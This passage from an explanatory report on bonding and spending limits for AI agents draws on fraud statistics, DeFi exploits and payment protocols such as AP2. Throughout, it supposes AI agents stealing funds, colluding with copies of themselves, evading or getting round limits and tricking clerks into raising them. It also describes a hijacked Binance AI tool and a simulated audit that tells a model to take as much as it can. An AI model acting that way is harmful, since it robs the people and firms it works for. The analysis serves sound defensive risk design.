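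The sample has limits too. According to Rowe's *Fraud ‘red flags’ and losses*, it consists of 2,402 cases that certified fraud examiners investigated in 143 countries. It leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and those that employers dealt with quietly. It also leaves out honest employees with the same access, so it can't show how likely someone in a given job is to steal. It records what employers lost, which may differ from what the thieves gained.

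A typical loss is a poor basis for sizing a bond because a few losses are enormous. Dean Dorton's *ACFE's 2026 Report to the Nations Highlights Ongoing Fraud Risks for Organizations* gives a median loss of $104,000 and total losses of more than $3.4 billion. The average loss is about $1.4 million, nearly 14 times the median.

### The trader who lost €4.9 billion

Formal authority can also be a bad guide to the loss an employee can cause. In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale discovered that Jérôme Kerviel, a junior trader, had secretly built up bets of about €50 billion on European shares, although the limit for his whole team was €125 million. He had hidden the risk by entering fictitious trades that seemed to cancel it out. The bank had lost about €4.9 billion by the time it closed his positions.

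Kerviel had not taken the money, but he stood to gain a larger bonus, worth at most hundreds of thousands of euros. The bank's loss was thousands of times that. If the bank had counted the team's limit as the funds he handled, a bond for 10% of those funds would have been €12.5 million, about a 400th of the loss.

A deterrent bond only has to exceed the gain. One slightly larger than Kerviel's bonus might have deterred him if he was acting alone, but an accomplice could have taken the other side of some of his trades and collected part of what the bank lost, which would also count as profit from corruption. A company that lets an AI agent trade should therefore base the bond on the positions the agent could build if it evaded its limits, unless the broker enforces those limits.

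Kerviel's case also shows how little a victim may recover. A court convicted him in 2010 and ordered him to repay the full €4.9 billion, but in 2016 an appeal court reduced the damages to €1 million because the bank's poor controls had contributed to the loss. Insurance may not cover the rest, because standard crime policies generally exclude trading losses.

### Counting the funds an AI agent handles

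"Funds handled" is a practical starting point for estimating how much an AI agent could take, because a company can calculate it from bank records and permissions without testing the agent's skill or guessing its motives. The pension rule also counts money a person could get control of. Applied to an agent, that measure is closer to an upper bound than the agent's normal spending is.

The 10% is harder to justify. Suppose the company puts $50,000 into the purchasing agent's account every month and the agent spends it all. The agent handles $600,000 a year, so the pension formula requires a $60,000 bond, which exceeds the $50,000 the agent could take at once. But if the company funds the account only once a year, the formula gives $5,000 for the same possible theft. If the company adds V dollars *n* times a year and the agent spends each payment before the next arrives, the bond exceeds V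 only when

0.1 × *n* × V > V,

which means *n* > 10. The cap breaks even this relationship for large accounts, because the bond stops growing at $500,000. A deterrent bond should instead cover the whole of the largest sum the agent could take before anyone stopped it, including any credit it can use.

Covering a tenth of the money is less dangerous with human employees because they often steal slowly. Frauds last about 12 months before discovery, according to Dean Dorton's account of the ACFE data. A clerk who takes $1,000 a week has stolen $13,000 when a quarterly audit catches the theft, even if the account holds far more. An AI agent could send all $50,000 in one payment, unless the bank enforces a spending limit. Human conspirators also need time to find and persuade one another, while copies of one model may not.

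Criminal law and the fear of losing a career also deter employees from stealing. If a theft would cost a clerk $300,000 in future pay and bring a prison sentence, a fidelity bond doesn't have to deter it. The low percentages in the formulas for people leave most of the deterrence to these other penalties, so the company can't use the same percentages for an agent whose operator is anonymous and may escape those penalties.

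### The Binance theft

The October 2026 theft from Binance, in which hackers turned one of the exchange's internal AI tools against it, shows how difficult it can be to say what such a tool handles. *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Binance's account that a tampered software download, a fake recruitment process and the AI tool helped the hackers reach the computers of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency. *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the FBI blamed the hacking group TraderTraitor.

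If an AI tool like this had no payments in its job description, a calculation of the funds it handled based on that description would have come to zero. Under the pension rule's wider test, which is based on the possibility of loss, the figure could have been billions of dollars, because the tool offered a route to people who could reach the wallets. The proxy is therefore useful only if the company also traces indirect access. A list of the accounts each tool can pay from would miss a tool that can read an engineer's passwords or send the engineer a file to open.

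The amount and speed of the theft also put it far outside the range of the legal formulas. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that the attackers had access to engineers' computers for months, but that the unauthorized withdrawals took less than four hours, an average of more than $26 million a minute. At that rate, the thieves would have taken $5 million, the highest requirement in any of the four rules, in about 11 seconds. The total was almost twice the combined losses in all 2,402 of the ACFE's cases.

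Radar Digital adds that $2.85 billion was blocked. If that money was part of the $6.34 billion, the thieves could have kept at most about $3.5 billion. A designer couldn't safely have counted on such a recovery, because it depended on how quickly others reacted. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, reports that Binance afterwards rebuilt its systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials, which reduced the access the next intruder could gain.

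According to Binance, the engineers were deceived rather than dishonest, so a fidelity bond on them would not have covered the loss. Recovering it would have required insurance against theft by outsiders.

### Crime policies and AI agents

Standard crime policies cover employee theft only when the thief is a person whom the policyholder employs and directs. An AI agent isn't an employee in this sense, so coverage depends largely on who was behind the theft:

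- If an employee uses the agent to steal, the employer can claim for employee theft, because the agent is only a tool.
- If the agent's outside operator steals, employee cover may not apply, because many policies exclude independent contractors.
- If a hacker hijacks the agent, the employer may be able to claim under computer fraud cover, if it bought any.
- If the agent steals without instructions from anyone, there may be no dishonest person for the policy to cover.

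Much of the policy wording in use predates AI agents. The Insurance Services Office's *Government Crime Policy* (2015), a standard form that a Connecticut town was using in 2021, covers losses "resulting directly" from specified events. US courts have disagreed about what "directly" means when a fraudster uses a computer to trick an employee into sending money. If somebody tricked an AI agent into sending money, an insurer could likewise argue that the loss wasn't direct.

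The Department of Labor explains that when a company handles a pension plan's money, the law's bonding requirement applies to the people who handle it and to those who supervise them. If a plan let an AI agent release payments, the agent's human supervisors would therefore need bonds. But those bonds would cover the supervisors' own fraud or dishonesty, so if the agent stole the money without any supervisor's involvement, the plan might recover nothing even though it had obeyed the law.

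The purchasing agent's company can avoid part of this problem by writing its own terms. It could require a bond that pays whenever the agent sends money to an unauthorized account, whether or not a person intended the theft. If an insurer provides the bond, the contract should let the insurer recover the payment from the operator. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could keep the stolen money and lose only the premium.

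## Economic audits and simulated attacks

The formulas for fidelity bonds do not account for how an employee might steal. A company that wants to estimate how much its own purchasing agent could gain by defecting can instead hire specialists to work out how somebody could profit from the agent's position. DeFi projects already buy such reviews, called economic audits, as well as code audits.

A code audit checks whether a program does what its documentation says. ChainSecurity's *Compound Comet Audit* compared a lending platform's source code with its documentation and reported 20 problems. The developers fixed 13 and accepted the risk of the other seven. An economic audit checks whether somebody could make money even when every program works as written. The lender in the flash loan example could pass a code audit, because its software correctly followed a price that anyone could manipulate.

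Code audits also rely on outside services without checking them. ChainSecurity's *AaveLabs AaveV4 Audit* says that such services "are assumed to behave according to their specification". KelpDAO's contracts passed their audits, but Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) points out that relying on one verifier was a configuration choice outside the auditors' scope.

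### Simulating a market

Compound, another lending platform, let people deposit $100 of ETH and borrow up to $75 of a dollar-pegged token. If the price of ETH fell and a loan exceeded 75% of the collateral's value, anyone could repay part of it and take collateral worth 5% more than the repayment. These liquidators protect the platform only while they can resell the collateral at a profit. Selling a lot of ETH at once lowers its price, and liquidators stop if the drop uses up the 5% bonus.

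Kao, Chitra and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Market Risk to Participants in the Compound Protocol*, tested how large Compound could grow before this happened. The researchers worked at Gauntlet, a firm that models financial risk. Their simulation had five steps:

1. Run Compound's actual contracts on a simulated Ethereum.
2. Create borrowers whose collateral and appetite for risk match those of past users.
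3. Generate a day of random ETH prices with a chosen volatility.
4. Let liquidators repay loans whenever they would profit after fees and the price drop caused by their own sales.
5. Count the run as a failure if more than 1% of the debt ends the day with too little collateral to cover it.

The study ran this simulation 30 times for each combination of volatility and total debt, assuming that people traded $100 million of ETH a day. Compound had about $25 million in outstanding loans. With a daily volatility of 20%, about the highest on record, no run failed even with ten times that much debt.

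Kao and colleagues put the chance of default below 1%, but 30 runs are too few to establish that. A system that defaulted 9.5% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 30 without a default. Clean results under similar and harsher conditions make such a high rate unlikely.

The larger problem for sizing a bond is that the simulation has no attacker trying to move prices. Prices change at random, so the result estimates what lenders might lose through bad luck. An analyst could add an attacker, but the simulation would then show only what that attacker's programmed strategy earns.

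### Searching for an attack

A search program chooses the attacker's actions itself. In *On the Just-In-Time Discovery of Profit-Generating Transactions in DeFi Protocols*, Zhou, Qin and colleagues (2021) built two such programs and gave them 96 possible actions and 25 assets.

The first program looks for profitable loops of trades. Suppose one A buys 2 B, one B buys 0.6 C, and one C buys 0.85 A. Trading around the loop turns 1 A into 2 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 1.02 A. The program replaces each exchange rate with its negative logarithm, so a loop is profitable if its logarithms add up to less than zero. Here the sum is −0.69 + 0.51 + 0.16 = −0.02. Standard algorithms find such loops quickly.

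The second program handles more complicated schemes. It describes each action as a logical formula and uses a theorem prover to search for amounts that would leave the trader richer. To save time, it first discards sequences of actions that look unpromising.

On 150 days of Ethereum history, the first program found trades worth about $1.64 million and the second found trades worth about $621,000. The second also rediscovered one of the February 2020 attacks on bZx, which had been possible for 69 days. Zhou and colleagues wanted the programs to find trades within seconds, before the next block, and they "do not claim to find optimal strategies".

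Replacing the algorithm with an AI model doesn't remove this limitation. *EvoPoC* (2026) ran the same search with several language models on the same set of contracts. Their totals ranged from just over $86 million to $110 million, so a designer using the weakest model would have reported about a fifth less than one using the strongest. Even the $110 million is only the best result among the models tested. In one case the tool triggered an unfair exchange rate but failed to turn it into a profit. *Price is Only the Symptom* (2026) finds that existing tools for detecting such flaws depend on predefined patterns, even when they use language models.

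A designer can run any number of searches, but they can only raise the lower bound on the maximum profit. If the searches find nothing, the maximum could still be any amount.

### Proving that no attack earns more

An upper bound requires a proof that covers every attack. *Clockwork Finance*, which also supplied the definition of extractable value, describes how to produce one. An analyst translates the contracts into a mathematical model and specifies the starting balances, the pending transactions and templates for the attacker's own transactions, with the amounts left blank. The analyst then states a claim, such as "the attacker can't earn more than zero", and the software either proves it or returns an attack that disproves it. In one real trade between two exchanges, the trader made 76 ETH, and the software found a way to make 123.

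The model deliberately ignores some conditions that would cancel a transaction, so it may include attacks that would fail in reality. This makes the bound too high but still safe. The proof does not cover kinds of transaction that the analyst left out of the templates, so an attack that uses them could extract more than the bound.

The number of possible orders also grows quickly, from 362,880 for nine transactions to 3.6 million for ten. For blocks with ten or more relevant transactions, the researchers sampled 400,000 orders at random, which again gives only a lower bound. Their estimate of $56 million a month in extractable value is a lower bound too, because it counts only gains from reordering existing transactions.

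Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino (2025), in *Certifying optimal MEV strategies with Lean*, avoid checking every sequence separately. The defender proposes a function g(*s*), never negative, for the most that an attacker could still extract from state *s*. The defender then proves, with a computer checking each step, that any move from *s* to a new state *s*′ satisfies

gain from the move ≤ g(*s*) − g(*s*′).

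When these inequalities are added up over a whole attack, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving

total gain ≤ g(start) − g(end) ≤ g(start).

They also prove that some attack earns exactly g(start), so the bound is as low as it can be.

The result applies to the exchange in the sandwich example, which holds $1 million and 1 million tokens. Suppose the token always trades for $1 elsewhere, and the customer insists on at least 90,000 tokens for $100,000. The customer can then lose at most $10,000, so that is the most anyone can extract, whatever their capital or skill. This includes the $9,091 that anyone could lawfully make through arbitrage.

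The proofs and examples took about 7,000 lines of code, even though the modeled exchange charges no fees and doesn't let people deposit or withdraw reserves. Leaving out deposits matters because earlier research found that an attacker can sometimes earn more by exploiting them. Bartoletti and colleagues warn that "omitting even a single adversarial move could lead to overlooked attacks".

The same warning applies to whole systems. A model that assumed KelpDAO's verifier was honest could have produced a valid proof that nobody could steal from the bridge. Runtime Verification, which sells formal modeling, recommends listing every party that a system trusts and working out what would happen if each were compromised.

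### Choosing a margin

Lending platforms rarely have a proof, so their reviewers add a margin to an estimate. The risk firm Chaos Labs usually caps the amount of a token that a platform accepts as collateral. It sets the cap at twice the amount that people could sell before the price fell by as much as the liquidators' bonus.

Sales are measured this way because liquidators lose money on anything beyond that amount. The factor of two is harder to justify. If the market can absorb only half the collateral at once, the cap is safe only if no more than half has to be sold at the same time. That is a reasonable assumption when many people hold small positions, but not when one person holds most of the collateral.

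### Two losses after a review

Venus, a lending platform on BNB Chain, used this rule for a thinly traded token called THE. In *Risk Parameter Updates* (2023), Chaos Labs advised against accepting THE as collateral, but its *THE Listing on BNB Core Pool* later recommended accepting it, with a cap of 2.4 million tokens and loans of up to 55% of their value. In February 2025, its *Risk Parameter Update* (2025) proposed doubling the cap, partly because the supply was "not highly concentrated". By April the cap was 12 million, and in *Risk Parameter Updates* (2025) Chaos Labs recommended raising it to 14.5 million, saying its simulations ensured that this added no risk.

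According to *THE Market Incident Post-Mortem*, an attacker then spent nine months building up 84% of Venus's collateral cap. On 15 March 2026, the attacker's wallets sent about 36 million more tokens directly to the Venus contract. Venus enforced the cap only on ordinary deposits but still counted these tokens as collateral. The attacker eventually had 53.2 million THE, 3.67 times the cap, and had pushed the price Venus used from about $0.26 to $0.51.

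The attacker borrowed $14.9 million against that collateral, which had a 55% lending limit. If the cap had worked, the attacker could have borrowed only about $4.1 million at the same inflated price. When the price collapsed, Venus was left with about $2.15 million in unpaid loans.

Chaos Labs relied on a cap that people could bypass and on an observation about concentration that was out of date by the time of the attack. Chainrisk's *Compound V3 Economic Audit Report* (2024) warns that market changes may make such findings unreliable.

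Venus also had warnings that it didn't act on. A 2023 code audit had identified the way around the cap, but Venus left it unfixed after an assessment found "no negative side effects". Rekt's *VENUS PROTOCOL* (2026) reports that a similar attack had cost Venus $717,000 on another blockchain a year earlier. According to the security firm Halborn, users had flagged the attacker's address, but Venus declined to intervene, citing decentralization.

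Nobody knows how much the attacker made, even with the full record of transactions. The post-mortem found no net gain on the blockchain but suggested that the attacker may have bet on the price of THE elsewhere. An audit limited to Venus's own contracts couldn't have put an upper bound on the profit from any such bets.

Aave's losses from the KelpDAO theft came from a risk outside the scope of its latest review. Chaos Labs reviewed Aave's lending limits for rsETH in January 2026, three months before the theft, but says the review covered market risk and not the security of Kelp's bridge. According to The Defiant, the limits were based on the assumption that rsETH would trade close to its intended value.

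Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) shows why that mattered. If all rsETH holders shared the loss, each token would lose about 15% of its value. Many borrowers had loans worth up to 95% of their collateral, so a $95 loan backed by $100 of rsETH would be left with only $85 of collateral. Although Aave's own contracts had worked as designed, it estimated $123.7 million in unpaid loans in that case, or $230.1 million if only holders on other blockchains bore the loss.

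### Who pays the auditor

A lending platform earns more when people borrow more, and it often pays for its own review. The Block's *DeFi startup Compound commissions stress test to simulate default risks* reports that Compound commissioned the Gauntlet study. Gauntlet's *Impact Measurement Part Four* describes 13 later proposals for Compound. Gauntlet raised borrowing limits every time, except for a cut for two tokens, which it later reversed. No loans went unpaid as a result, so the record fits good advice as well as a wish to please the client.

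Reviewers sometimes recommend restrictions. Gauntlet urged Aave to stop accepting more of a token called CRV because one user held so much of it, but the proposal failed in a vote. Some reviewers also share in the losses. In 2022, a trader's failed bet against CRV left Aave with about $1.6 million in unpaid loans. Coinspeaker's *AAVE Proposes to Repay Excess Debt in CRV Market for Aave V2* (2022) reported a plan to cover part of the loss with a refund from Gauntlet. *[ARC] Repay excess debt in CRV market for Aave V2 ETH* says the loss was well within the range Gauntlet had projected.

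The operator of the purchasing agent would save money if an auditor underestimated the possible theft, so the company should choose the auditor. A machine-checked proof reduces the need to trust the auditor because anyone can rerun it, but someone independent still has to check that the model matches the real system.

### Auditing an AI agent's permissions

Recent work on AI agents has concentrated on listing and restricting permissions, not on pricing them. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a standard record of how much an agent can do without a human, along with its tools, credentials, memory, external actions and logs. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how permissions spread across several agents can combine. An economic audit could start from the same information and add a dollar figure wherever possible. For the purchasing agent, using figures from earlier examples, the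 list might look like this:

| What to record | What the agent has | Most it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Money it can send | The company's account | $50,000 |
| Credit it can use | 20 suppliers, $20,000 each | $400,000 |
| Credentials | A login to the flawed payment software | $2 million in other departments' accounts |
| Information it can read | Suppliers' sealed bids | Unknown |
| Approvals it can give | Confirming deliveries that it ordered | Weakens the checks on payments |

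Having an AI model draw up the list is risky. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes a study in which leading models omitted permissions a task required and granted sensitive or unused ones.

The auditor could then build a copy of the company's systems with invented money and simulated suppliers, and tell a strong model to take as much as it can. Suppose its best attempt takes $62,000, while the amounts in the table add up to $2.45 million before counting the bids. A bond of $70,000 would be safe only if the company could prove that the agent couldn't take the rest, for example by showing that the login can't open other departments' accounts.

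Tests of safeguards have a similar weakness. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares an agent's actions with a plan for its task and flags those that don't fit. Its estimate counts an attack as stopped if the system flags the first malicious action. This assumes that the agent doesn't then find another route, but a dishonest operator could keep trying.

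An auditor can't yet reliably simulate some parts of the purchasing agent's work. Software playing a supplier can't show whether a real salesperson would accept a kickback or report it, and no test can establish what a competitor would pay for the bids. The auditor also can't copy the internal systems of the bank or the suppliers without their cooperation, so the test wouldn't reveal any flaws in those systems that the agent could exploit.

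## Capping what can be lost

The company may never find out how much its purchasing agent could take with enough skill. It can avoid the question by limiting the money the agent can reach and requiring a bond slightly larger than that limit. The limit also protects against hackers and honest mistakes, which a bond can't deter. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde that tried to tip somebody $100 worth of cryptocurrency and sent $450,000 worth instead. Nobody can normally reverse a blockchain payment, so a limit has to stop an oversized one in advance.

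### An allowance that refills

Suppose the company's bank lets the agent spend up to $5,000 at once and restores $500 an hour until the allowance is back at $5,000. A thief does best by waiting until the allowance is full, taking all of it, and then taking each refill until somebody cuts off the agent's access. Therefore

largest loss = capacity + refill rate × delay before access is cut.

If the delay is 12 hours, the largest loss is $5,000 + $500 × 12 = $11,000. The operator's $10,000 bond is $1,000 too small, but it would be enough if the company could cut off access within nine hours, which would lower the largest loss to $9,500.

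A daily limit that resets at a fixed time lets an agent spend twice the limit within minutes. If the limit is $5,000 and resets at midnight, the agent can spend $5,000 just before midnight and another $5,000 just after.

The delay starts at the first theft rather than the first alarm. An agent that overpays an accomplice by $50 an hour might never set off an alarm, and it would give away $36,000 in 30 days. The company therefore also needs to limit total spending over a longer period, which it does by paying only $50,000 into the account each month.

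### Limits in decentralized finance

MakerDAO, now called Sky, sets a debt ceiling on borrowing against each type of collateral. Its developers wanted the ceilings to rise with demand without a vote each time, but not so fast that a borrower could exploit them. *Module DC-IAM*, from an operating manual for the platform, describes three settings: a maximum ceiling, a gap between the ceiling and current borrowing, and a waiting period between increases. If people have borrowed 90 DAI (Maker's dollar-pegged token), the ceiling is 100 and the gap is 20, anyone can raise the ceiling to 110. According to MakerDAO's *Debt Ceiling Instant Access Module* (2020), the wait stops a borrower from repeatedly borrowing up to the ceiling and raising it until it reaches the maximum.

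If the wait has already expired, though, a borrower can use up the gap, raise the ceiling at once and use up the new gap too, so the capacity in the formula is twice the gap. The borrower in an earlier example exploited a slow price update to borrow almost 67 cents against tokens that cost 60 cents. With a $10 million gap, that borrower could take $20 million against tokens costing $18 million, for a profit of $2 million.

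Limits tend to grow with the business. In October 2024, MakerDAO (2024) proposed a gap of 400 million DAI and a 12-hour wait for the part of its system that exchanges DAI for USDC. NewsBTC reports that in June 2026, after USDC reserves had grown by 108%, advisers proposed doubling the gap. Any bond based on the old limit would also have to double.

Spark, a related project, limits a program that moves its funds between lending platforms. Its developers assume that a thief could take complete control of the program, which is also a sensible assumption about an AI agent. A smart contract holds the money and lets the program send it only to approved platforms, up to an amount it calculates for each one:

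amount available = min(amount left + refill rate × time since the last update, capacity).

If nobody has set a limit for a platform, the contract treats the limit as zero, so forgetting a setting blocks payments instead of allowing them. Someone other than the program's operator can freeze the contract. Developers call a wallet "programmable" if its own code enforces rules like these, and they could give one to an AI agent.

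In February 2026, Spark's voters changed the limits on deposits of USDT, another dollar-pegged token, into the lending platform Aave. Spark (2026) proposed cutting the capacity from $50 million to $10 million and raising the refill rate from $25 million a day to $1 billion a day. We can use the formula to calculate how this changes the maximum that a faulty or hijacked program could deposit.

| Delay before someone freezes the program | Old limits | New limits |
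|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $50.2 million | $16.9 million |
| 1 hour | $51.0 million | $51.7 million |
| 12 hours | $62.5 million | $510 million |

The new limits are safer only if Spark can react within about 59 minutes. These figures measure deposits that a failure at Aave could put at risk. A thief couldn't take those deposits, because the program can't send money anywhere else, but could still waste some of Spark's money by making the program trade repeatedly at bad prices. The developers account for these losses when they set limits.

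### A limit that held and one that attackers removed

Ronin's bridge lost $622 million in 2022 and had withdrawal limits by August 2024. That month, a faulty upgrade set the required number of approvals to zero, which, according to the security firm Three Sigma, made the bridge accept any signature. The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024) reports that about 4,000 ETH and 2 million USDC left the bridge, the most it allowed for each in a single transaction. This was about 1.4% of the more than $850 million the bridge held. Ronin paused the bridge about 40 minutes after someone spotted the first withdrawal, and credited the limit with preventing further damage.

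The limit was probably only part of the reason more wasn't lost. It applied to each transaction, so unless the bridge had another limit, a thief could have withdrawn the maximum of both tokens in every 12-second block and reached $850 million in about 15 minutes. The attacker in this case returned the money. An allowance that covered all withdrawals would have protected the bridge better. KelpDAO halted its contracts 46 minutes after its theft, so an allowance of $10 million that refilled at $1 million an hour would have kept its $292 million loss below $11 million.

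Limits are no use if an attacker can change them. Garcia (2026) reports that the DeFi platform Drift lost $280 million on 1 April 2026, after attackers took over its Security Council's powers. They had apparently tricked council members into approving transactions in advance. Drift said in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026) that the attackers introduced a malicious token and removed "all pre-set withdrawal limits". Halborn says they deposited hundreds of millions of the new tokens at an artificial price of $1 each and made 31 withdrawals in 12 minutes.

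A few days earlier, Drift had removed the waiting period for such changes. A waiting period works if it is longer than the owner needs to notice and cancel a change. MakerDAO applies the wait only to increases, so anyone can immediately lower a debt ceiling that exceeds the gap. In April 2025, MakerDAO (2025) also asked voters to approve a 48-hour delay, up from 18 hours, before their decisions take effect. The longer delay gives more time to spot an attack but slows legitimate changes.

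The purchasing agent's bank should likewise require a person to approve any increase in the limit, and the agent must not have access to that person's login or email. If the agent could raise the limit itself or trick a clerk into doing so, the company should size the bond as if there were no limit.

### Spending mandates for AI agents

Retailers and payment companies are starting to offer such limits for AI agents. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Walmart announced a feature that would let customers set a spending limit and require approval before an agent buys anything. FIS, a payments processor, called for virtual cards with built-in limits and lists of permitted merchants.

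Google developed a more general system, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group. A purchase without a person present works as follows:

1. The user approves a digitally signed mandate. It can set a range for each payment, a total budget, permitted merchants, dates and how often the agent may pay.
2. The agent finds something to buy, fills in the merchant and price, and signs the result with its own key.
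3. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the purchase against the mandate before releasing them.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires conventional software to do the checking, so the agent can't persuade an AI model to make an exception. The check also happens outside the company that runs the agent. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not buy it. With an ordinary login, the retailer sees only that the agent is allowed to buy, and only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy.

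Checking the limit on a single payment is easy, because the amount is in the request. A checker can enforce a total budget only if it keeps a record of earlier payments, as AP2's *Payment Mandate* points out. FARIGATE, a vendor whose software checks AP2 mandates, records budgets and frequency limits but doesn't yet enforce them.

The example mandate in the AP2 specification allows a payment of up to $200 and expires after an hour. Under AP2's rules, the agent is not to present another mandate unless the merchant or payment company has rejected the previous one, which is meant to prevent several purchases under the same mandate. A dishonest agent could ignore this rule and, if nobody else counts the payments, make 50 of them in the hour and spend $10,000. A list of permitted merchants would help, unless one of them was an accomplice.

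AP2 recommends giving each mandate the shortest practical life, which may be the main protection against a hijacked agent. BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a competing design, criticizes AP2 for lacking a way to revoke an agent's permission while the agent is running. If the criticism is right, the delay in the formula could last until the mandate expires, which is at most an hour for an hour-long mandate but could be weeks for a monthly one.

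### Budgets that depend on test results

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes giving larger budgets to AI agents that do better on three tests. These measure how well an agent follows constraints when its instructions are compressed, whether it resists fabricated information, and how it responds to conflicting facts and pressure in ethical dilemmas. Each tier has a budget ceiling, and an agent's worst result determines its tier, so a high score on one test can't make up for a low score on another.

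Suppose the tiers begin at scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and have ceilings of $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000. An agent that scores 0.9, 0.85 and 0.65 gets a ceiling of $10,000. Baxi also reduces scores as they age, multiplying them by

e^(−λ × time since the test).

If λ is 0.01 a week, the lowest score drops below 0.6 after about eight weeks, and the ceiling falls to $1,000 unless the agent passes a new test. Agents also face random tests in between. Changing a model's weights cancels its certification.

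Baxi proves that an agent's exposure, meaning the total penalties in its contracts, can't exceed its ceiling. This doesn't limit what the agent could gain by breaking those contracts, since an agent whose contracts carry $10,000 in penalties might control an account holding $1 million. The proof also assumes that someone enforces the ceilings, and Baxi leaves the means of enforcement and any practical trial to future work. High scores would also offer little protection against a dishonest operator, who could instruct a reliable agent to steal.

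Another of Baxi's theorems is that the economy never becomes less safe as agents join, where safety is the average of each agent's lowest score, weighted by exposure. The proof is wrong. If an agent with a lowest score of 0.6 joins one with 0.9, and both have the same exposure, the average falls to 0.75. Total exposure also doubles, because each agent has its own ceiling.

### Many identities and many limits

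Suppose the online marketplace from the earlier example, which holds $50 million of buyers' money, gives each agent an allowance of $5,000 that refills at $500 an hour. An operator who registers 1,000 agents can take

1,000 × $11,000 = $11 million

in 12 hours. The theft is still unprofitable if every agent has its own bond of more than $11,000. If the operator shows the marketplace a single $12,000 bond for all of them, it makes almost $11 million.

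Owners can easily evade individual limits by using other people's names, so the marketplace could instead set a single limit on total withdrawals. If that limit has a capacity of $100,000 and refills at $10,000 an hour, agents can take at most $220,000 in 12 hours, whether they belong to one owner or are copies of a model acting together. Sky's *Security Mechanisms* describes limits at both levels for the sale of collateral from failed loans, one for each type of collateral and another for the total.

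A saboteur can use up a shared limit and block everyone else. A similar attack on MakerDAO's automatic ceilings can stop people from borrowing against a type of collateral. *Module DC-IAM* treats this as a minor risk because the platform can switch off the automatic adjustment.

A single agent can also have several limits that add up. The purchasing agent's bank allowance doesn't restrict what it buys on credit, and 20 suppliers each offer it $20,000 of credit, so it could misuse $411,000 in cash and goods rather than $11,000. To keep the total at $11,000, the company would have to close the credit accounts or require a person to approve orders on them. The collateral cap at Venus failed for a related reason, because it didn't cover every way of adding collateral.

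### Gains that bypass the limit

A spending limit doesn't cap gains that come from outside the account. In earlier examples, the operator valued the suppliers' sealed bids at $15,000 and made $150,000 from a short position when the agent cancelled an important order. Together with the $11,000 allowance, these gains require a bond of more than $176,000. Reducing the allowance to zero would lower the required bond only to $165,000.

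An allowance for information, such as a maximum number of documents a day, doesn't work well either, because one document may be worth more than thousands of others and the company can't get a secret back. For influence, the company can at least limit the size of the contracts the agent may award without review.

### Choosing between a limit and a bond

Tight limits can cause losses or inconvenience users. Spark raised its limits in February 2026 partly because it expected the old ones to leave USDT idle at a loss. *Module DC-IAM* notes that a gap of 100,000 DAI would be a problem for anyone wanting to borrow more than that at once.

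The purchasing agent's company can compare this cost with the cost of a larger bond. Let C be the capacity, *r* the yearly cost of capital, *a* the cost of having a person approve an order, and N(C) the number of orders a year that are larger than C. Then

yearly cost = *r* × (C + refill rate × delay) + *a* × N(C).

Suppose capital costs 10% a year, each approval costs $50 in staff time and delay, the refill rate is still $500 an hour, and the response time is still 12 hours. The table leaves out supplier credit and gains outside the account.

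| Capacity | Largest loss | Yearly cost of the bond | Orders needing approval | Cost of approvals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $7,000 | $700 | 130 | $6,500 | $7,200 |
| $5,000 | $11,000 | $1,100 | 30 | $1,500 | $2,600 |
| $10,000 | $16,000 | $1,600 | 12 | $600 | $2,200 |
| $20,000 | $26,000 | $2,600 | 4 | $200 | $2,800 |
| No limit | $50,000 | $5,000 | 0 | $0 | $5,000 |

A capacity of $10,000 is the cheapest. A company worried about hackers might still choose $5,000, which costs only $400 more a year and reduces the amount a hacker could take by $5,000. The calculation assumes that whoever approves the larger orders would recognize a fraudulent one.

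Lowering the refill rate may reduce the largest loss with less disruption. The agent spends $50,000 a month, or about $70 an hour, so a refill of $500 an hour is about seven times its average need. With a capacity of $5,000, cutting the refill to $100 an hour lowers the largest loss from $11,000 to $6,200. But after a $5,000 order, the allowance would take 50 hours to recover instead of 10, and the next large order might have to wait.

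Faster detection lowers the loss without blocking any orders. At a refill rate of $500 an hour, each hour cut from the delay reduces the required bond by $500 and the bond's annual cost by $50. Reducing the delay from 12 hours to one would save $550 a year for a single agent, which wouldn't cover the cost of overnight monitoring, but it would save $550,000 a year for an operator with 1,000 separately bonded agents.
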